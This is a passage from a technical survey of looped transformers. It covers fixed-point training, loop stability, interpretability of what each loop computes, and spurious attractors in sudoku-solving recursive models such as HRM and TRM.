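The solver uses Anderson acceleration, which combines recent states and residuals to estimate where the residual would be zero. For x → 0.5x + 1, the residual is 1 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at x = 2, the fixed point.

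The baselines were ordinary Transformers and Parcae with an average of eight loops. Validation perplexity, where lower is better, was as follows:

| Parameters | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

Training also took 25% to 31% less computation than it did for Parcae. The largest Attractor Model scored 26.8 on CORE, which combines several benchmarks, against 25.5 for a larger Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and twice the training data. The Transformer had the lower validation perplexity, at 11.95, so the claim in *Solve the Loop* that the Attractor Model outperforms it is true for CORE but not for perplexity.

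It is unclear how much of the gain comes from solving for a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* describes the models as matched in parameters, but its listed settings show 37 layers for the largest Attractor Model and 18 layers of the same width for both baselines. The parameter counts can match only if the baselines have many of their parameters outside these layers. The paper does not report results for a 37-layer Transformer, which would be the natural control. Matching parameters also favours models that reuse their weights. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that in concurrent work, looped models mostly perform worse than ordinary ones at equal computation. However, a plot in *Solve the Loop* shows its own models performing better on one language benchmark at equal training computation.

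After training, the Attractor Models perform best with a single refinement step, and almost as well when y₀ is decoded with no refinement. *Solve the Loop* calls this equilibrium internalization and suggests that training moves the backbone's proposal towards the fixed point because the backbone has more capacity than the refining module. The backbone has 35 of the largest model's 37 layers, so at test time that model is close to an ordinary 35-layer Transformer. Its good results are therefore weak evidence that iteration helps a model reason. Parcae, by contrast, kept improving up to about eight loops.

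The puzzle tests are more relevant to iteration, because the models used in them have no backbone. Each round of solving starts from the previous round's final state, as in TRM. After training on about 1,000 examples per task, an Attractor Model with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of hard sudokus and 93.1% of hard mazes. With 7 million parameters, it solved 54.3% and 46.7%, while TRM solved 74.7% and 85.3%. Solving for the fixed point therefore did better than TRM's fixed number of updates only at the larger size, where TRM solved no puzzles.

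*Solve the Loop* also argues that fixed-point training keeps a loop stable automatically. As an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, (I − J)⁻¹ grows without bound, and the exploding gradient is supposed to stop training from crossing into instability. But an eigenvalue can also leave the stable range at −1, where the corresponding factor is only 0.5. The one-step gradient omits this factor, so it doesn't explode near 1 either. According to the main text, the language models were trained with the one-step gradient, although the listed settings give a fuller solve for the largest model. The better evidence for stability is that the states converge. In the 60-million-parameter model, 99.7% of tokens reached the residual threshold, compared with 12.4% when the module received y₀ only as its starting state.

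### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from the drop in Ouro's accuracy when it runs for too many loops. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 76.9% on GSM8K with two loops and 75.2% with four, but 58.2% with eight. But in the same tests, the retrofitted Llama and OLMo models, which use input injection, had slightly higher average scores at eight loops than at four, though far lower than Ouro's throughout.

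To find the cause, Yang and colleagues trained one-layer looped models to add four-digit numbers, using four loops in training and many more in testing. The placement of normalisation mattered much more than its type. When normalisation acted only inside the layer, the state kept growing, and accuracy held for a while before collapsing. When it also rescaled the layer's output, the state stayed bounded, but accuracy fell sooner as the state settled on values that gave wrong answers. Penalising the distance between successive states barely helped in either case.

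Their proposed training method, STARS, makes two changes. It draws the number of loops at random for each batch, and it adds a penalty on the Jacobian J at the state where the loop stops:

loss = 0.9 × prediction loss + 0.1 × ‖Jv‖²

Here v is a random vector of length 1. Yang and colleagues describe ‖Jv‖ as a one-step estimate of the spectral radius. Averaged over random directions, ‖Jv‖² equals the sum of J's squared entries divided by the number of dimensions, so it penalizes the overall size of J, a kind of penalty they reject as too restrictive. A single unstable direction may barely change this average. If J multiplies lengths by 1.1 in one of a thousand directions and by 0.1 in the rest, the average penalty is 0.011, compared with 0.010 if the factor is 0.1 in every direction. The method may therefore work by making the map contract more in general.

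On the addition task, the STARS model stayed at 100% accuracy for every number of loops tested. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro on 400,000 mathematics problems, with and without their method. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Loops at test time | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
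| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS raises the peak and makes the fall smaller, but it takes about twice as much training compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The model still loses more than eight points between four and eight loops, even though training sampled loop counts of up to 16. If the state had settled by loop four, four more loops would have changed almost nothing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more loops don't always help, and their results for Ouro show a slower decline rather than convergence.

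### Varying the number of loops

Training with random loop counts can stabilise a model without any penalty on the Jacobian. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes the difficulty as selecting among many trajectories that fit the training problems, only some of which still work on longer ones. A model that always stops at loop five can learn a trajectory that gives the right answer only at that loop. Varying the stopping point raises the training loss for such a trajectory.

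Huang and colleagues found that models trained with exactly five loops had the lowest perplexity at five but got much worse at other depths. Models trained with varying depths were steadier and slightly worse at five. Surprisingly, the models trained at one depth also had fixed points. When the small versions ran for up to 1,024 loops, the fixed-depth model passed a strict convergence test on 206 of 304 passages and the varied-depth model on 191. The context before the last token typically needed more than a hundred loops to settle. The state at loop five was closer to the final state in the varied-depth model. Computing the last token from context frozen at loop five instead of fully settled context moved its final state by 27% in the fixed-depth model and 3% in the varied-depth model.

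A model that stays stable when run for more loops than in training doesn't necessarily give better answers. *dLoop* (2026) trained a looped diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once, with up to three extra loops. Its GSM8K accuracy was 79.2% with two extra loops and 78.2% with three. With four and five extra loops, more than it was trained with, accuracy was 78.1% and 78.4%. Prairie and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of more loops levels off in Parcae.

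### The cost of contraction

Labovich notes that a loop without injection ends in the same state whatever its input if it brings every pair of states closer together by at least a fixed factor. A loop that contracts only near its attractors can still keep some information about the input, because different inputs can start in different basins. The addition model of Yang and colleagues has no injection, yet it answers correctly after its state has settled. It could do this by having ten basins at each digit's position. Eight digits could then settle into 100 million combinations, and later tokens could get information about the settled states through attention. Yang and colleagues don't test whether the model works this way.

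Injection keeps the input available, but contraction still limits how sharply the fixed point can depend on it. Suppose that each pass shrinks distances between states to at most κ times their size, and that changing the injected input from e to e′ moves the result of one pass by at most L‖e − e′‖. The fixed points then satisfy

‖z*(e) − z*(e′)‖ ≤ L‖e − e′‖ / (1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5 and L = 1, the fixed point can move at most twice as far as the input. Two sudokus that differ in one clue can have very different solutions, so the layers before or after such a loop would have to amplify the difference.

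The carried-over state can also cancel part of the injected input. Huang and colleagues removed the component of the state that lies along the input, as well as one normalisation step, and validation perplexity fell by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with Parcae's injection method. So the cancellation slightly worsens these models' predictions.

Strong contraction also limits the number of useful passes. If every pass shrinks the error to a tenth, three passes shrink it a thousandfold and later ones change almost nothing. A low spectral radius only at the fixed point doesn't impose this limit, because the state can go through a long calculation before it gets near that point. STARS is more restrictive, since it penalises the Jacobian at the state the model reaches after a random number of loops. When Yang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.15 or 0.2, the model struggled to learn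 addition. This is the most direct evidence that too much contraction harms learning, but it comes from a one-layer model on one task, and it doesn't show whether the model lost information about its input or had too few useful passes.

Yang and colleagues also assume that a model has finished reasoning when it reaches a stable fixed point. Their addition experiments are evidence against this as a general rule, because the loops that rescaled each layer's output settled into states that gave wrong answers.

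## What is computed from one loop to the next

Convergence measures show how far a hidden state moves on each loop, but not what the loop computes. A loop might carry out one step of a calculation, like a line of written working, or it might only refine a rough answer. Small looped models trained on multi-step puzzles carry out successive steps as they loop, sometimes several per loop. In the released language models, the loops mostly repeat the same stages of processing, and a search for intermediate results appearing in order found little sign of them.

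### Two ways to read a hidden state

The logit lens decodes an intermediate state as if it were the final one. It applies the model's last normalisation and its output matrix W to the state h:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to an intermediate hidden state. At the end of each of Ouro's loops, this gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Elsewhere, training has not fitted the states to the output matrix, so if the result is nonsense, the state may lack the information or may hold it in another form.

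A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on recorded states to predict something they already know, such as the intermediate result of a sum. It can find information that the output matrix ignores, but it may also pick up accidental patterns in the data. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on shuffled labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

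Suppose a state holds two numbers and the output matrix uses only the first. The logit lens doesn't reveal the second, but a probe can recover it, even if no later loop uses it. To find out whether the model relies on the second number, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying part of the state from one run into another.

### The same stages in every loop

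Earlier research found that ordinary transformers process text in stages as it passes through the layers. Blayney and colleagues looked for three of these stages in looped models:

- Mixing: attention moves information between tokens. They measured how evenly each token spreads its attention, on a scale from 0 to 1. A token that can attend to four tokens scores 1 if it attends to all four equally, 0.5 if it splits its attention between two, and 0 if it attends to only one.
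- Embedding: the model builds a useful representation of the text. They trained a linear probe at every layer to choose the answers to multiple-choice science questions.
- Refinement: the model sharpens its prediction of the next token. They scored the same questions with the logit lens.

In most of the models, each loop goes through stages like those of an ordinary model. The mixing scores across the retrofitted Llama's layers had a correlation of 0.89 with those of an ordinary Llama. Parcae's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of a version trained with one loop, and Ouro's had a correlation of 0.47 with Llama's. The retrofitted model inherited its layers from Llama, so its high correlation isn't surprising. Parcae and Ouro are better evidence because they developed their stages during training.

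Huginn is an exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's repeated normalisation, which prevents the very large activations that drive the mixing stages in ordinary models. When they removed these activations from the retrofitted Llama, its stages also stopped resembling those of the original Llama.

Huginn's loops improve its representation of the text. The probe's accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports a similar pattern in Huginn's accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt, which rose from 45% to 62% over 16 loops, with 95% of the gain by loops 8 to 10. This fits Huginn's convergence rate, which leaves only about 5% of the initial distance to the fixed point after ten loops. However, this correlation doesn't show whether the early loops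 carry out distinct steps or gradually improve a single estimate.

Ouro has no coda to turn its state into a prediction, so the looped layers have to do this. Blayney and colleagues found that in later loops, logit-lens accuracy fell in the early layers and recovered by the end of the loop. The early layers convert the state out of the form suited to prediction, and the later layers convert it back.

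*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tested this with a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The prompt never names Italy, but the concept is present in the middle layers of Ouro's second and third loops. A linear map fitted to the model's average behaviour could carry the concept from the middle of a loop to its end, but not from one loop to the next. Each loop therefore seems to rebuild the concept from the prediction-like state it receives. So the early layers take the state out of its prediction-like form without necessarily losing the content of the previous loop's prediction.

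Loops can repeat the same stages and still do different work. A loop that looks up the next entry in a list would spread its attention in much the same way whichever entry it needed, so a new step and a repeated one would get similar mixing scores. There is some evidence that Ouro's loops do differ. When a prompt states the answer to its question, the smaller Ouro model gives that answer less than an even share of attention in the first loop. By the third loop, that attention has risen 16-fold, to about twice an even share.

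For most tokens, later loops don't change the model's top prediction. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* found that in six of eight models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer already had their final top prediction after the first loop. The top prediction switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. A model that writes out its working may need little hidden reasoning for any one token, so answers without written working are a better place to look for hidden steps.

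### Looking for a chain of thought in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran that test on Huginn. They gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to reply with only the final answer. If Huginn worked through the sum in order, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent in its hidden states before the answer, 7.

Lu and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 loops and decoded the state after each of the four layers in the loop. They used the logit lens and a coda lens, which passes the state through Huginn's coda before decoding it. The two lenses could give very different results for the same state. After the fourth layer, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "clarification". Lu and colleagues chose the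 coda lens for the fourth layer, because the coda normally receives that layer's output, and the logit lens for the third.

Lu and colleagues then tracked where the intermediate result and the answer ranked among all possible tokens. Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly, and they kept the 67 correct cases in which both results were single digits and differed from each other. In these, both tokens climbed the ranking quickly in the early loops, with the answer generally ahead, whereas step-by-step working would put the intermediate result ahead first. In most examples the two tokens swapped places around loop 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model could be re-evaluating its answer, but they don't test this.

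This is weak evidence against hidden steps. Both lenses decode the tokens Huginn is likely to output, and a model can use an intermediate result without being likely to output it. With accuracy this low, some of the 67 answers may also be correct by chance, without any hidden chain of steps. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools could have missed a subtler chain.

Their results on GSM8K are harder to dismiss. Without written working, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with up to 256. With written working and 64 loops, accuracy was 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. The extra loops therefore don't replace the written steps.

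The newer Jacobian lens translates a hidden state into words by estimating how changes in that state affect a later one. On Huginn, it works over a distance of about two loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used a series of these lenses and found recognisable concepts in Huginn's states through all 16 loops. Interventions on the injected input showed that Huginn keeps recomputing these concepts from the text rather than storing them. These results are good evidence that the states contain meaningful content, but not that the loops carry out a sequence of steps.

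### Following a permutation

Ordinary text rarely has a known correct answer for each intermediate step, so Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped transformers on a puzzle that does. The model reads a shuffled list of 16 arrows that form one closed cycle. It then gets a starting node and a number of hops, and has to name the node reached by following the arrows for that many hops.

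In one of their examples, the start is 3 and the number of hops is 4. The list includes these arrows, in some shuffled order:

6 → 2, 3 → 11, 2 → 9, 11 → 6

To solve it by hand, find the arrow that starts at 3, which leads to 11. The arrow from 11 leads to 6, the one from 6 leads to 2, and the one from 2 leads to 9. Each lookup needs the result of the previous one. A simple looped algorithm could store the current node and the number of hops left, and then apply one rule: if any hops are left, follow an arrow and subtract one, and otherwise do nothing. Its states would be

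(3, 4) → (11, 3) → (6, 2) → (2, 1) → (9, 0) → (9, 0) → …

The state (9, 0) is a fixed point. A trained model could solve the puzzle quite differently, so Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to find where each node on the walk became readable. They counted a node as readable once the probe's selectivity reached 50 percentage points. For four-hop walks, one model with four layers and eight loops gave the results below, shown with the nodes from the example:

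| Hop | Node | First readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | end of loop 2 |
| 2 | 6 | third layer of loop 3 |
| 3 | 2 | third layer of loop 4 |
| 4 | 9 | end of loop 4 |

The nodes appear in the order of the walk, although training scored only the model's output after the last loop. The model uses two loops for the first hop and then completes two hops in the fourth loop, so it is less regular than the simple algorithm.

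The number of hops per loop depended on how many loops the model had. On eight-hop walks, models with 16 loops took about one hop per loop in two of three training runs. They finished by loop 12, and no further nodes became readable in the remaining loops. Models with four loops took several hops per loop. But one 16-loop model answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly although hops 2 to 7 never became readable, so even on this task a model can succeed without readable intermediate steps.

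Depth alone doesn't produce this orderly sequence. An ordinary 32-layer transformer failed the task in all five runs at the learning rate that suited the looped model. At a lower rate it succeeded in four of five, but most of the nodes became readable only in its last eight layers.

To test whether the model uses the information the probes find, Sesodia and colleagues replaced states in one run with states from a second run that had the same arrows but a different starting node. In their example, a four-hop walk from node 3 ends at 9, and one from node 0 ends at 7. When the second run's state replaces the first's after loop 2, the model finishes the second walk and answers 7. On six-hop walks, a copy made after loop 2 always gave the second run's answer in two of three models. In the third, this happened only when the copy was made after loop 6.

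The copied state determines the answer, but it might already contain the final node instead of the current position. A stricter test copies the state from a run with different arrows. If the state holds only a position, the model should continue from there along the arrows of the run that receives the copy. Only one of five models did this more often than chance, and only in 19% of its answers. There is therefore good evidence for the order in which nodes become readable, but not for the idea that the model reads the current node and follows the next arrow in each loop.

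The study also suggests why Lu and colleagues may have found so little in Huginn. The logit lens picked up the successive nodes in only one training run for each number of loops, while probes usually found them. Sesodia and colleagues point out that Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, on text that mostly has no correct intermediate steps. Nobody has shown that probes would reveal a similar sequence in Huginn.

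### How many steps per loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a simple rule for the number of steps per loop. In one of their tasks, the input is a list of ways to rearrange four objects, and the model has to give the combined rearrangement at every position in the list. Each loop extended the solved part of the list by a roughly constant number of positions. That number was close to the average the training schedule required:

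positions per loop ≈ length of the list in training / number of loops in training

Models trained with as many loops as positions solved one position per loop, those with half as many loops solved two, and those with a quarter as many solved four. This pattern held over an eightfold range, but not on every task. Models that tracked whether a running count was odd or even never solved fewer than 1 to 1.5 positions per loop.

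An intervention experiment also supports this account. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position partway through a run, the damage spread only to later positions that the model hadn't yet solved. The boundary between damaged and undamaged positions moved along the list at the measured speed.

Other models vary their speed from one question to the next. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that the same model could advance mainly one node per loop on one walk and mainly two on another. They then froze the model and trained linear maps, each of which adjusted the state before one extra loop. With one map, the loop advanced one node in 99.6% of cases, up from 48.2% without a map, and with another it advanced two nodes in 98.2%. The maps act on each token separately and can't look up arrows, so the frozen layers must do the lookup. The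 state entering a loop therefore helps determine what the same weights compute.

### The approach to a fixed point

At a fixed point, each layer repeats exactly what it did on the previous pass, so any reasoning that produced the answer must have happened before the model reached that point. In the walk from 3 to 9, the simple algorithm ends at (9, 0). A three-hop walk from 11 also ends at (9, 0), so we can read the answer from the final state but can't tell which path led to it.

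Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers can learn only a limited amount from late loops, because once a model has settled, skipping a loop is harmless and successive loops look alike, whether the model got there by a step-by-step algorithm or a shortcut. They trained 64 small models that all had perfect accuracy on sequences of the training length but had accuracies from 0% to 100% on longer ones. In all 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping a single loop never spoiled a correct answer. Similarity between loops didn't predict which models would handle longer sequences either. In later experiments, measures of how far the solved part of the sequence had advanced were better predictors than measures of convergence.

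The argument shows where any reasoning would have to happen, but not that it happens. The map x → 0.5x + 1, for example, approaches its fixed point without producing any intermediate results. A model can also complete a calculation without reaching a fixed point. On lists of 32 items, some of Zhang and colleagues' models reached 97% accuracy after 16 loops but fell to 78% after 48, so the state kept changing after loop 16.

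Training affects whether a model stays at the answer after reaching it. Wu, Hu and Zhang trained pairs of models on eight-hop walks with eight loops. One model in each pair got feedback only on the final node, and the other on the correct node after every loop. When they ran a ninth loop, the models trained on the final node stayed at the answer, while those trained on every step reasoned in clear steps but moved on to the next node.

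In the small models, the evidence that loops do useful work before settling is causal, because changing the state partway changes the result in predictable ways. In Huginn, the improvement over the first ten loops is only correlational evidence. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) adds correlational evidence from sudoku. It scores how much training examples influence each loop and finds that this influence fades more slowly over the loops on harder puzzles.

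There is also causal evidence from a larger model, Ouro, but only after extra training. Wu, Hu and Zhang fine-tuned the 2.6-billion-parameter model, using four loops, to track a letter through up to four transfers from person to person. It failed all 256 test questions with eight transfers, but answered 251 correctly when a trained map adjusted its state between loops. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads in the fourth loop from the adjusted runs into unadjusted ones gave 248 correct answers. Ouro's loops can therefore learn to carry out several steps each, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so in ordinary use.

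## Correct and incorrect fixed points in puzzle-solving models

A properly set sudoku has exactly one solution, and a computer can check an answer instantly. Researchers can therefore decode a model's state after every loop and see whether a settled state is also correct, which is rarely possible with ordinary text. Most of this work uses HRM and TRM, two small puzzle-solving networks. Both can settle on a wrong answer, although in most of TRM's lasting failures the state never settles.

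### How HRM and TRM fill in a grid

HRM receives a sudoku as 81 tokens, one per cell. It starts from a fixed hidden state and repeatedly applies one update map F, and each application is a segment:

zⁱ⁺¹ = F(zⁱ, x)

Every segment receives the embedded puzzle x as input. Within a segment, a fast module updates its state four times and a slow module twice. The fast module's state resets at the start of each segment, so only the slow module's state z carries over. After any segment, an output layer can turn z into a digit for every cell at once, and a small halting layer determines whether to stop. HRM normally runs for at most 16 segments. Its design does not force it to keep the printed clues.

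TRM uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. It has a working state z and an answer state y, and repeats two updates:

z ← f(x + y + z), several times
y ← f(y + z), once

One TRM step contains several rounds of these updates. On sudoku, each step applies 42 layers, so the usual 16 steps apply 672. Both networks apply the same map repeatedly, with the puzzle held fixed, so the terms "fixed point" and "basin" apply in their exact sense, as they do in Huginn.

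The standard test is Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 training puzzles and more than 400,000 very hard test puzzles. HRM solves 55.0% of the test puzzles. Repeating the same layers is essential to results like this. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained an ordinary network with 42 separate layers, which solved 93.8% of the training puzzles but 2.6% of the test puzzles. A network with two layers repeated 21 times did about as well in training and solved 32.6% of the test puzzles.

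### Very easy puzzles

HRM's designers assumed that once the state encodes the solution, further segments do not change it. Ren and Liu found that this holds on the hard test puzzles. They then made very easy puzzles by blanking out a single row or cell in completed grids. On these, HRM's state stayed stable only about 75% of the time. In one example, HRM had the right answer for two segments and then overwrote it with wrong digits. Occasionally it never got the grid right, even with one cell missing.

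Ren and Liu attribute the failures on simple puzzles to the training data. HRM trains only on very hard puzzles, with the one-step gradient, so it gets little training in starting from a nearly finished grid. To test this, they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in. The failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9%. This result is good support for their explanation, and it also means that the architecture doesn't guarantee a fixed point at the solution. HRM has to learn one, and may learn it only for puzzles like those in its training set.

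### Long plateaus and sudden solutions

HRM's error on a single puzzle drops quickly to a fairly low level, stays flat for many segments and then often falls to zero within one or a few. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from one segment to the next, which looks like gradual refinement, but sudden drops at different times are enough to produce this smooth average. For example, if ten puzzles have the same error and one is solved at each segment while the other errors stay flat, the average error falls by a tenth of its starting value each time.

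Ren and Liu sort the trajectories into four kinds:

- Trivial success: the state reaches the solution in the first few segments.
- Non-trivial success: the state lingers in one region for many segments, then leaps away and reaches the solution almost at once.
- Trivial failure: the state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- Non-trivial failure: the state converges, but to a wrong answer. This is a spurious fixed point.

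They show an example of each but don't report how common each kind is.

### A map of two rival attractors

For one non-trivial success, Ren and Liu took the plane spanned by the trajectory's first two principal components and started HRM from many points on it. From points near the correct fixed point, HRM reached the solution in one or two segments, but from points near the misleading one, it got stuck for a large and variable number of segments, or for the whole run. A clear line separated the two groups of starting points.

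Each point on the map records how an actual run turned out, so the map is better evidence than an ordinary projection, which can make even a random walk look structured. But the map covers only two of the state's tens of thousands of dimensions, so a point that attracts from every direction in the plane could still repel in some other direction.

The misleading point may be a saddle, which attracts in some directions and repels in others, rather than a true attractor. In a non-trivial success, HRM's run leaves the misleading point, and a deterministic map can't carry a state out of a true attractor's basin. The map (x, y) → (0.5x, 1.2y), for example, has a saddle at the origin. From (1, 0.001), the state is at about (0.001, 0.006) after ten steps and seems to have settled, but y passes 1 at step 38. From (1, 0.000001), that takes 76 steps. Small differences in the starting state can therefore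 cause large differences in how long it stays near the saddle.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, argue that saddles explain long runs in several looped models, including TRM. They found that slow trajectories pass near saddles whose decoded answers are almost right, such as sudoku grids with a repeated digit. To see where the saddles come from, they trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of equations with eight unknowns. Early in training it had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong. When it began to solve the problems, the wrong ones became saddles, which they confirmed by finding unstable eigenvalues in the Jacobian. Ren and Liu give no eigenvalues for HRM's misleading point, so it could be a saddle too.

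Ren and Liu also looked for something that HRM might be minimising. They counted rule violations in the decoded grid:

E = Σ max(0, count − 1), summed over every digit in every row, column and box

A row reading 1 2 3 4 5 5 5 8 9 contributes 2 to E, because 5 appears two more times than it should. On Ren and Liu's map, the misleading point lies in a shallow dip of E. E rises slightly along the straight line from there to the correct point, then falls to zero. If HRM did reduce E at every segment, this rise would explain why it gets stuck, but Ren and Liu warn that it would be premature to say that HRM optimises E.

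The count also ignores the clues. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows a TRM run that settled on a grid obeying every row, column and box rule but contradicting a printed clue, so E is zero even though the answer is wrong.

### Most lasting failures keep moving

Efstathiou and Balwani (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, found a similar pattern in TRM, which forms a hypothesis early and then mostly stabilises it without refining it. Failed runs stay at what they call stable high-loss attractors. The error can stay steady while the state keeps moving, so these attractors are not necessarily wrong fixed points. In the failures that Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) describe in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, the state oscillates within a bounded region and never converges.

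Many apparent failures are unfinished computations. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 very hard sudokus for 512 steps instead of 16. The share solved at least once rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in the version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the version without it. In the attention version, the puzzles solved late took a median of 62 steps. The state kept moving at a roughly constant rate until the solution appeared, made an unusually large jump on that step and then slowed sharply. Of the 875 puzzles solved, 859 stayed solved for the rest of the run. The model lost the solutions to the other 16 but recovered them by the end. On the 125 unsolved puzzles, the state was still moving strongly at step 512. These puzzles were no harder than the rest by the dataset's ratings.

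Even the solved states aren't stable in every direction over a single step. In the attention version, a small disturbance along the state's direction of travel typically shrank to less than a third of its size, while one in the worst direction grew about 27-fold. Sixteen steps later, the worst-direction disturbance had typically fallen to about a tenth of its original size. In the other version, it was still nearly twice its original size, so the test doesn't show whether those solved states attract in every direction.

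Shi and colleagues gave one TRM network far more time, up to an average of 6,400 steps per puzzle, and classified the 4,320 sudokus that it still got wrong:

| What the state was doing | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nearly at rest | 239 |
| Moving irregularly | 4,073 |
| Repeating a short cycle | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 6 |

Only 239 of these failures (5.5%) had settled, but the states they reached look like spurious attractors. Their estimated spectral radii were all below 1, with a median of 0.92, although only 128 of the estimates had converged. Shi and colleagues also disturbed each state 16 times with random noise as large as the state. After 64 more steps, every run gave the same wrong answer as before.

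Only 6.8% of those runs had returned to the original state. Slow convergence is a simpler explanation for this than the other runs having escaped elsewhere. At a spectral radius of 0.92, 64 steps shrink an error only about 200-fold, which is far too little to bring the state back within the test's strict limit.

### Restarts, noise and altered puzzles

If the starting point determines which basin a run ends in, trying several starting points should help. Ren and Liu found no reliable way to vary the starting point by adding noise to HRM's state, so they varied the puzzle and the network instead. They relabelled the digits, for example by swapping 1s and 7s, had the model solve nine such versions and translated the answers back. Separately, they ran ten checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in the second half of training. They counted runs that didn't halt within the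 limit as failures and took the most common answer from the rest.

| Method | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0 |
| Easier training puzzles added | 59.9 |
| Several checkpoints | 64.2 |
| Relabelled inputs | 73.2 |
| Easier puzzles and relabelled inputs | 78.4 |
| Easier puzzles and several checkpoints | 79.3 |
| Several checkpoints and relabelled inputs | 85.4 |
| All three | 96.9 |

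Relabelling changes the input x and a new checkpoint changes the weights, so each run has a different update map with its own fixed points. The large gains therefore don't come from running one map from different starting states. They also depend on the task. On hard mazes, using several checkpoints raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while swapping the start and the goal raised it only to 76.7%. Ren and Liu found that spurious attractors were rarer on these mazes and that most failures came from unstable answers.

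Adding noise to TRM's state is a cleaner test because it leaves the map unchanged. Efstathiou and Balwani added noise to the starting answer state and came close to the best published sudoku results without retraining. Sghaier and colleagues added noise at every step, ran each puzzle 100 times and kept the answer with the highest halting score. This raised sudoku accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75%. On one puzzle that TRM normally fails, 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the solution and the other 92 stayed stuck.

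Noise helps most in the early steps. In a test with 25 runs per puzzle on several puzzle types, accuracy was 91.8% with noise at every step, 89.6% with noise only at the start and 85.6% with noise only in the second half. Without noise, giving a single run a hundred times as many steps raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 83.4%. Shi and colleagues similarly found that, on puzzles TRM had failed to solve, noise became much less effective after only two steps. It is less clear which of TRM's two states to disturb, and *Resample the Answer* (2026) describes the evidence from training as mixed.

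Shi and colleagues' own method, input-conditioned search, changes the map on purpose:

1. Run TRM on the original puzzle, and stop if the halting score is high enough.
2. Otherwise, find cells where the two leading digits have similar scores. Write a digit other than TRM's current choice into one of them as if it were a clue, and run again from the original starting state.
3. Keep the most promising altered puzzles and add further digits to them.
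4. If that fails, try equivalent versions of the original puzzle, such as relabelled ones.

This solved 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 98.3% for the noise method on the same networks, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The restart in step 2 is crucial. For the 239 settled failures, Shi and colleagues inserted digits suggested by TRM's scores and later checked which ones were correct. With a correct digit inserted, TRM solved the puzzle in 73.9% of 602 attempts when it restarted from the original starting state, but in none when it continued from the state where it was stuck.

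Adding a constant c to the map x → x + 0.5(x − x³) to represent the altered input can show why. As before, 1 is the right answer and −0.1 is the usual start, which leads to −1 when c = 0. At c = 0.1, the attractors move from −1 and 1 to −0.88 and 1.09, and the boundary between them moves from 0 to −0.21. The usual start is now above the boundary and leads to 1.09, but a state stuck at −1 only moves to −0.88. At c = 0.2, the wrong attractor and the boundary point have met and vanished, so even the stuck state eventually reaches 1.16.

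Both cases occur in trained networks. In 422 of Shi and colleagues' tests, the network reached a wrong resting state when it started from the stuck state, and the correct one when it started fresh on the same altered puzzle. The estimated spectral radius was below 1 at both resting states. Many of these estimates hadn't converged, but this is still the best evidence for rival attractors under a single map. Shi and colleagues also proved with computer assistance that a wrong attractor can vanish in the second way in small networks for 4 × 4 sudokus. For the full-size networks, they have only numerical evidence.

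### Low residual, wrong answer

To make correct attractors easier to reach, Huang, Geng and Kolter trained TRM-style networks from random starting states, with a little noise at every step. At the usual 16 steps, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 86.4% on sudoku, but from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes with a single shortest path. Running the sudoku network for 64 steps raised its accuracy to 93.0%, and using 128 restarts of 64 steps each raised it to 99.8%.

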